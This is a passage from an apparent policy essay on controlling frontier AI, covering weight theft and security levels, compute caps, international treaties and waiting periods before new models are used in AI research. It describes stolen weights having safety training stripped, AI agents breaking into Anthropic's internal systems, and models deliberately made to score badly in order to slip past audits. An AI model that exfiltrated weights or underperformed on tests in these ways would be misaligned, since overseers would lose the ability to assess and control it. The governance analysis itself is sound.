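If a regulator orders a company to stop using a model, the weights are still on the company's disks. This is a serious weakness in any limit that takes effect only after training. By the time tests show that a model is over the limit, anyone with the weights and enough hardware could run it, so the law has to deal with the weights as well as the model's release.

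### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

Suppose the 29-day run described earlier produces a model with a trillion weights, and the developer stores each one in two bytes:

10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

The model's weights fit on one ordinary hard drive, which costs perhaps $100. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips for the training run cost about $139 million, more than a million times as much. Sending the weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 27 minutes.

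Running a stolen copy is also fairly cheap. The model fits on 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together cost $64 an hour to rent. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights: the computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture. The architecture is the design that the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

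Stolen weights don't come with the filters in a commercial product, which are separate software. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, points out that whoever steals the weights can also remove the model's safety training.

The size of the weights file gives the developer some protection, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. A popular model that writes 100 billion tokens a day sends out roughly 400 gigabytes of text. A thief who could send out another 400 gigabytes a day unnoticed would have the whole file in five days. If only a few testers used the model and it wrote 100 million tokens a day, a thief who could only match that output would need almost 14 years. A developer can therefore set a much tighter cap on outgoing data for an unreleased model than for a popular one.

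### Four remedies

A developer whose model turns out to exceed the limit could delete it, put it in secure storage, restrict its use, or train the dangerous ability out of it.

Deletion is the most thorough, and an inspector could watch it happen. The hard part is knowing that nothing is left. The final weights may be on servers in several data centres and in backups, and the last few checkpoints will be almost as capable. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. If there are 20 copies and the developer has a 2% chance of overlooking each, the chance that at least one survives is:

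1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

A register of fingerprints, like the one annawang proposes, would help an inspector recognise a surviving copy, but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint. Access logs are more useful because they can show who copied the weights and where, if the developer has kept the logs honestly. But no inspection of the company can prove that a thief or a former employee has no copy.

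The company would also still have its data and methods, so it could train the model again. If training efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, a second run a year later would cost only $23 million to $70 million. Deleting the methods too would be almost impossible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. Deleting the weights would still help if the government can detect large training runs, because the company would need one to get its model back.

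Locking a model away means encrypting the weights, storing them on machines with no outside connection, and dividing the key so that nobody can unlock them alone. A regulator could hold part of the key and periodically check that the stored file still matches its fingerprint. This would show that the file was intact, but not that it was the only copy. Unlike deletion, storage in principle lets researchers study the model later. However, OpenAI did not let the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in run the research model it had locked away.

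Storage has to stay secure for as long as the model is dangerous. A 5% chance of theft each year adds up to a 40% chance over ten years. But securing an old model may stop mattering long before then, because other developers catch up. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the leading models. It cautions that the newer result does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability. If they do, locking away or deleting one company's model gives the public some months to repair vulnerable software but does not provide lasting safety.

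In April 2026, Anthropic tried restricting use of Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, by giving access only to selected testers. The restriction seems to have failed within a day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* adds that they came in through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors, and that one of them worked for a contractor. Because they had access to the model but not its weights, Anthropic could still shut them out, which is much easier than trying to recover a stolen file.

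The last option is to train the model to refuse or fail at dangerous tasks. An inspector can test the altered model, but tests are poor at showing that an ability is gone. The developer also keeps the original weights unless it deletes them.

AE Studio, a company that worked with Anthropic researchers on the problem, reports a more durable result from a method called GRAM. Its model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. This is promising, though a state could try harder than the simulated attackers did. GRAM also probably works better for facts about viruses than for hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skill. Because GRAM is a way of pre-training a model, a developer has to choose it before the run starts and can't use it to repair a model that already exists.

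| Remedy | What an inspector could check | What could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the model | That the developer erases every copy it has listed | A hidden copy, or a second training run |
| Lock it away | The storage, the keys and the file's fingerprint | Theft, or a decision to unlock it |
| Restrict its use | The list of users and the logs | Leaked access, or theft |
| Train the ability out | Test results for the altered model | Retraining, or a copy of the original weights |

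None of these remedies works once the weights are public. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A government can order websites to take down the weights, which will stop casual users but not anyone who already has them.

The same is true if the developer publishes the weights deliberately, so a test before publication is the last chance to act. In July 2026 Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It does want mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to a summary, *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)*.

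### How well developers protect their weights

The usual measure of weight security is RAND's 2024 scale of five security levels. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, and a developer at that level should be able to keep out that class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to keep out |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort |
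| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The experts disagreed much more about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so SL4 and SL5 are the least certain levels.

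Developers don't announce which security level they have reached, and the available estimates are informal. Thiergart, who co-led a task force on SL5, thought in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts them at about SL3. That is an improvement, but a state could probably still steal the weights if it tried hard enough.

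Whether SL3 is enough depends on the model. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time because the main worry was criminals stealing weights and publishing them. It also argued that real assurance would require SL5, but that no company should adopt SL5 alone while less careful rivals rush ahead. The case for stopping at SL3 is weaker for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking, because a state would have much more reason to steal it.

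In October 2026, researchers from Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in a programme that pays people to report flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or weights, and that they had earlier spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

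This is weak evidence that someone could steal Anthropic's weights, because a company can guard its weights more closely than its sales records. It is better evidence that someone could steal Anthropic's methods, since RAND lists internal communications as one place where technical insights are found. A month earlier, researchers testing OpenAI's security had reached the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

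### Copying the ability without the weights

Someone who can only query a model can still copy part of what it does by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to many questions. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $100,000. The copy is rarely as good as the original at everything, but it may be good at whatever the questions covered.

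RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attacks, although the attacker never obtains the weights. American developers have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)* calls for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which it describes as a way for adversaries to build stronger models with fewer chips. A crackdown would have to distinguish such copying from ordinary work, because distillation is a standard technique that developers also use on their own models.

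Keeping a model unreleased is a good defence against distillation by outsiders, but the developer can still distill it. A company that expected an order to delete its model could first use it to train a smaller one, then delete the original in front of an inspector. A deletion order would therefore need to cover any model trained on the illegal model's outputs.

### Requiring security before training

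Since none of the remedies is reliable after a theft, the weights need protection as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be partway through the training run. A law could forbid anyone to start training a model expected to exceed a certain capability level until specified defences are in place. Such a law would be a capability-based limit on training, which contradicts the collapse argument's preliminary conclusion that capability-based limits can constrain only what happens after training.

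The rule would still need a forecast, but a mistaken forecast would do less damage than under a ban. If the forecast is too high, the developer has paid for more security than it needed but still has its model. A legislature could therefore accept more false alarms and set the trigger low. Officials could also inspect the building, the network and the rules on staff access before the training run begins.

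Company policies already connect security to capability. METR found that twelve such policies commonly include both capability thresholds and protection for weights. The plans are less developed at higher security levels, though. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* observed that Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4, and that Anthropic had promised to protect against states in the future but had little plan for doing so.

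In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It did so mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and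 security work.

No test result could have triggered this delay, because the model did not exist. Anthropic acted on what it expected of the next generation.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and be using its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. That is possible, and outsiders can't easily check. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost about $200 million, so any company would look for other uses for them. The delay could still serve its purpose, since the next generation's weights would not exist until the defences were ready. But post-training can also make a model much more capable, so a law based on Anthropic's delay should cover large post-training runs as well.

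### Could a law require it?

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required protection against unauthorised access before training began, but it selected which models to cover by their compute and training cost. A newer law could keep compute as a first filter and make the required security depend on the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities. For example, a developer might need SL3 security before training a model that it expected to rate High for hacking on OpenAI's scale, and SL4 if it could not rule out a Critical rating.

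Inspectors would have to judge whether a developer had reached the security level. They could hire people to try to break in, but a failed attempt doesn't prove there is no way in. A foreign intelligence service may be more skilled and patient than any team the inspectors hire.

The most contentious choice would be which security level to require. Nobody appears to have reached SL5, which Thiergart expects to require cooperation between the industry and the government. In 2025, her task force aimed to make SL5 an option for American developers within three years. A law that demanded SL5 today would therefore ban frontier training, probably until at least 2028.

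*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises proposals that only block dangerous deployments, partly because they ignore theft. Westover wants security to help determine how fast companies develop AI, but he grants that it might be better to continue until models are good enough to help secure the company's systems, and pause then. This is a good reason not to insist on SL5 immediately. However, thieves would badly want a model that can find the holes in a company's defences.

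The usual objection to slowing down, competition with China, is less persuasive against a security rule because preventing theft also protects the American lead. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay and says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months and a theft would eliminate it, then considering only lead time, a six-week delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by at least about 15 percentage points. With a six-month lead, the reduction would have to be about 23 points.

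A legislature could also phase in the requirement during the run. The developer might start training at SL3 and have to reach SL4 before any checkpoint scored above a set level on a hacking test. If the model reached that score first, training would stop until SL4 was in place. The developer would have a strong reason to finish the security work early, since each day of delay would keep its chips from training the model. The law would have to set the score low enough to allow for overshoot, because the weights would already be worth stealing while the developer waited for the test results.

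## What control do limits on inputs give that limits on capability lose?

Nobody can reliably take back dangerous weights once they exist, so the safest course would be never to create them. A compute cap can achieve this without anyone predicting or testing what a model will do. An official only has to compare the number of operations in the developer's training plan with the legal maximum.

### Refusing before the money is spent

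Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and would produce a model worth $3 billion to its developer. If the government forbids the run in advance, the developer loses the $2 billion profit it expected. If the government bans the model after training, the developer loses the full $3 billion, because it has already spent the $1 billion. The developer therefore has more reason to fight the later ban.

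The timing can also change what a careful official should decide. Suppose the model would do $2.5 billion of harm. Before training, the harm exceeds the $2 billion profit, so the official should refuse. After training, a ban would destroy $3 billion of value to prevent $2.5 billion of harm, so the official should approve the model. A developer that expects this has a reason to train the model before seeking approval.

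Political pressure also makes a limit harder to enforce after a training run than before it. Before the run, only the developer knows what it stands to lose. Afterwards, customers may have tried the model, investors may be counting on the revenue, and a foreign rival may be about to release something similar.

The example assumes that the developer saves $1 billion by not training. If the developer owns its chips, it has already paid for most of the run, and it saves that money only if it can put the chips to other good use. A capability-based limit could also apply before training, but officials would then have to defend a forecast of specific abilities against a developer with billions of dollars at stake, and a forecast is much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

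### Few chip makers and large buildings

Governments can control compute partly because few firms make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, so this control may weaken.

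Large computing sites are also hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, measure sites in units of the H100, a common Nvidia chip. They assume each H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, which gives the times below.

| Chips at a secret site | Could other countries find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
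| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Yes, easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps not | 4 months | 32 years |

A country would struggle to secretly exceed a training compute cap of 10^26 FLOP. Enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors, because a site small enough to go unnoticed could exceed it in two weeks.

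### Checking on a rival country

A government can order a company on its own territory to hand over a model for testing, but it can't give that order to another government. The rival would have to grant access, and could offer a weaker model or one trained to fail the tests. But a government can roughly estimate a rival's total compute without its cooperation, using satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) similarly separates the checks that one country can make alone from those that need both.

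Outside checks reveal how much computing power a country has, but not what it uses the power for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a forum post by David (in Somerville), concludes that the tools for telling these uses apart are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on satellites and inspectors to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

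Secure monitoring built into chips might take two to five years to develop, but simpler methods may help in the meantime. Scher and colleagues note that, as of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables at sites that only run models for customers.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to build, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further, because many models larger than the treaty would allow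 already exist and some have public weights.

Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. The government concerned would submit the training code, the data and the expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could see checkpoints, and the treaty's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site.

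The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit capability, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The collapse argument starts from the same problem. They also want the cap to apply before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, inspectors would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, and detecting dangerous work by an existing model is much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

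A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that an agency keep lowering the cap, but the agency would then have to monitor ever smaller computers. To keep pace, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three.

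Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty would therefore also ban research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Such oversight is conceivable because the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but a few people testing a new idea on ordinary computers could escape notice. Officials would also have to judge which research makes AI generally more capable, and the compute cap was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

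The MIRI researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. The United States would also give up its lead, and secrets could leak to inspectors. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction.

### A slower path in "Plan A"

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a detailed scenario for a less restrictive agreement, called Plan A. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Development continues slowly, and companies publish all their AI research, which allows dozens of others to catch up. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen described spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

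MIRI's treaty would suppress improvements in training methods, while Plan A would make them public. Publication makes secret progress less of an advantage and lets governments see what companies are doing. It also gives better methods to anyone who has hidden chips, so Plan A depends even more on finding those chips.

The agreement relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that breaks the deal can expect others to destroy its data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that even a few days' delay could be too long. If countries hold back software research while their stock of chips grows, a country that breaks the deal can immediately use all those chips. It might greatly improve its models, or move the weights elsewhere, before anyone destroys its data centres.

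### How companies would account for their compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project also proposed a limit that one country could impose at home. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, but the company would still decide the size of each training run.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how to measure that share. A company would first log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type and number of chip-hours, the code and data, and any further jobs it started. For a job that runs a model, the log would also record which model, how much text it processed and whether the output would later help train another model.

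The company would then convert all its chip-hours to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. "Capabilities" work includes training stronger models, testing new methods, preparing training data and using models internally to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen's illustration shows how an allocation might change under a limit of 20%:

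| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a 20% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities work, including customer output used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

An outside auditor would verify the figures. Each report would also estimate its own error and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that class really went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one mislabelled project would be in the sample is:

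1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description, and sampling the log can't reveal chips the company left out of it.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% could be using 21%.

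Limits on capability also need records of how companies use their chips, because a regulator can't test a checkpoint from a training run it doesn't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any rule on AI development by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

### What a 15% cap might achieve

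The group's headline estimate, a rough one, is that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and quickly produce far more capable successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that making companies wait 60 days before using new models in research would delay it by about four months. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

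The length of the delay depends on how much research slows when it gets less compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that 3.5 times the compute might make research 1.9 times as fast. Cutting capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 15% would leave it with 4.4 times less. If Parrack's ratio holds, research would take about 2.1 times as long, so 11 months of work would take 23. That 12-month delay happens to match the one-year estimate, but it would be shorter if AI researchers learned to make progress with fewer experiments.

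The estimate also holds only if the leading companies obey the cap and the auditors measure it well. The January start date was optimistic too, because the group published the proposal only six weeks before.

Because the cap is a share, it would loosen as companies bought more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, in a little over two years 15% of it would be as much compute as 66% is today. Better methods would weaken the cap further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2.

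A cap on training runs alone could also lead to a sudden jump in capability. Lifland points out that companies would keep improving their methods while they waited for permission to train, and could apply all the improvements at once when permission came. Others could steal the improvements in the meantime. This is a good reason to cap research as well, though doing so makes the rule harder to define.

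### Disputes over what to cap

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary between capabilities and safety work is too fuzzy to draw exactly. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade, but it would prevent companies from shifting compute to safety. They propose exceptions for some safety and product work, and would rather restrict harmless research by mistake than let useful capabilities research through.

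Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the need to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company would have to use perhaps 25% of its compute for "transparent" safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. It could still choose projects that made its models more capable, but its competitors would benefit too. Publication would make serious violations easier to spot, but it would be a poor way to handle research on dangerous pathogens or cyberattacks.

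A cap on training runs would also block harmless work. Suppose that 5 of every 100 runs like the earlier $1 billion example would produce a dangerous model. A cap that blocked all 100 would cost developers $200 billion in lost profit, while perfect tests after training would block only the five dangerous models, at a cost of $15 billion. The cap is worth the extra $185 billion only if waiting for the tests would allow more than $37 billion of additional harm per dangerous model. That makes the cap easy to justify for someone who thinks the next large run might lead to human extinction, but not for someone who mainly expects cyberattacks costing $1 billion.

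A cap on research compute is less blunt because the company can choose what to give up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap with a progressive tax below it, to give companies a reason to drop their least valuable research first.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that raises a different doubt, about where the extra compute for safety should come from. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research improved on this by no more than one percentage point. Dean and Larsen's example does nearly the opposite, giving most of the freed compute to customers. But the regulator in Gan's model also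 limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is little evidence about a slowdown lasting decades. The result also depends on safety research being effective.

Competition with China is another objection to a cap in one country. Parrack thinks the United States can adopt one without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could match Chinese research with a fraction of that compute. This argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown can't last long enough in any case, because the necessary research will take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

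Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people support "pacing" without agreeing on what it means, and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed. The choice between capping a training run and capping a share of research compute is a good example, since the two rules would stop different work and need different inspectors.

### Letting capability set the cap

A test result comes too late to prevent the training run that produced the model, but it can be used to decide how much compute the next run may use. Under the plan Lifland and colleagues proposed in August, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and at least 25% to transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including internal ones, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too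 slow.

Suppose a legislature wants the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by no more than 7 points a year, but tests show it rising by 14 under a 15% cap on research compute. If the index rises in proportion to the speed of research, that speed has to be halved. By Parrack's ratio, halving it means cutting research compute to about a quarter, so the new cap would be just under 4%.

One mistaken measurement would do limited damage, because officials could correct the cap after the next round. They would need to test models inside the companies, since a developer that hid its progress would get a looser cap. MIRI's draft would similarly have its technical body evaluate the medium-sized models it allows and use the results to revise the compute thresholds.

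OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss. Developers can forecast loss accurately, so this limit could rule out a training plan before the run began. Pachocki recognises that it would miss improvements made after pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game the limit. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. The three authors would use perplexity alongside other limits.

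A general measure is also a poor guide to any one dangerous ability, and a sudden jump in capability could come between two adjustments of the cap. A legislature could therefore specify the response in advance. If any company's checkpoint passed a set score on a hacking test, the law might immediately cut the cap on capabilities work from 15% to 5% for every company, and keep it there until the government confirmed that their safeguards were adequate.

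## Can limits on using new models for AI research slow training?

AI companies build each new model partly with the last one. A law that makes a company wait before using a newly trained model for AI research can therefore slow the next training run without capping anyone's compute. The rule will delay that run even if officials can't predict what the new model will be able to do and have to test it after training, as the collapse argument assumes.

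### How a waiting period works

Amodei's November essay, which Lifland quotes, proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Suppose a company would need 365 days to develop each new model without help from AI. Its researchers use model A, which makes their work 1.92 times as fast, and have just finished model B, which would make it 2.78 times as fast. With no waiting period, they switch to B at once and finish model C in 131 days.

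Under a 90-day wait, testers examine B while the researchers carry on with A. In those 90 days, they get through 173 days' worth of unaided work. They then switch to B and finish the rest in another 69 days. C arrives after 159 days, which is only four weeks late. In general:

delay = length of wait × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new one)

A wait has more effect when the new model is much better than the old one. If model C makes research 10.2 times as fast, the company could use it to develop model D in 36 days. A 90-day wait before using C would nearly triple that time.

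| Wait before use in research | Days to develop C | Days to develop D | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131 | 36 | None |
| 14 days | 136 | 46 | 15 days |
| 60 days | 150 | 79 | 62 days |
| 90 days | 159 | 101 | 93 days |
| Nine months | 190 | 157 | 180 days |

These speeds are invented, but Lifland and colleagues expect the same pattern, with the largest effect if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. They think this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that will happen, since those people would expect the rule to change little.

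A waiting period also gives testers time to find faults in a model before it can pass them on to models it helps build. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking ability, so a 14-day wait could have ended before the tests were finished. annawang thinks the wait should grow as models improve, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents or very long tasks, take longer to appear.

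### From 14 days to a permanent cap

Anthropic has adopted the shortest version of such a limit, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which covers the first 14 days after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. If self-improving AI were six generations away from a dangerous level, six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue on older models.

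Amodei defends the wait by arguing that even a short one stops a company from immediately using a new model to work on the next. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

The AI Futures Project wants much longer waits. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap, and Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a nine-month rule would keep researchers about 10 points behind the newest models. If progress were twice as fast, they would be 21 points behind.

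A legislature could also cap the capability of the models that companies use for research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) call this a "freeze" and call a rule based on a model's age a "lag". A lag eventually lets companies use every model, while a freeze keeps them from using any model above the cap unless the government raises it. Westover suggests a simple freeze by date, which would ban AI researchers from using any model made after January 2026. Lifland and colleagues think one country could hold a cap constant only if it set the cap fairly high.

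### How much time the rule might buy

Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the pause.

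The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's version would cover only significant improvements. The estimate for 14 days assumes Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

Using the same model, Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September of the value of "an extra year or two", but his 60-day waiting period alone would provide about a third of a year. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

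Changing one assumption can move that model's dates by much more than a waiting period would. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the model to ask how quickly AI will learn to judge whether an improvement on a test will be useful in practice. In the adapted model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if AI learns this as quickly as other research skills, and in February 2029 if it learns this more slowly.

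The benefit of a wait also depends on how much new models really speed up research. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses this formula, from Ryan Greenblatt:

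software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a new model doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. Waiting 90 days to use that model would delay progress by 28 days, compared with 45 if progress depended on labour alone. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute are the better policy.

elifland and romeo also lean slightly towards compute caps, but ideally they would use both. A cap slows research immediately, when models still do only part of the work, while a lag has more effect later.

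### What counts as "significantly more capable"?

Anthropic's trial applies to models that advance the frontier, which could mean Anthropic's own frontier or the whole industry's. Under the second reading, Anthropic could use a new model immediately if a rival already had a better one.

annawang would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait. Like the retesting rule for daily updates described earlier, this would stop a company from escaping through a series of small improvements. Harmless models would be exempt because the rule would apply only above a minimum level of capability.

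A developer could try to escape the rule by deliberately making a model score badly. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this in two ways. They could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and they could have AI systems search the developer's records for signs that the developer had trained the model to underperform.

Because annawang's wait applies to each checkpoint separately, a 10-day wait would always let staff at a company that updated its model every day use the weights from 10 days earlier. In an emergency, an auditor could approve early use of one checkpoint, for example if a newly corrected model could stop an older one that was already causing damage.

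The developer could keep training a model during its waiting period. annawang chose not to forbid this because a ban would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up better methods to use all at once later. But allowing it creates a loophole, because a company could set the model real research problems during reinforcement learning and keep the answers. The law would need to treat that as research.

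### What counts as research?

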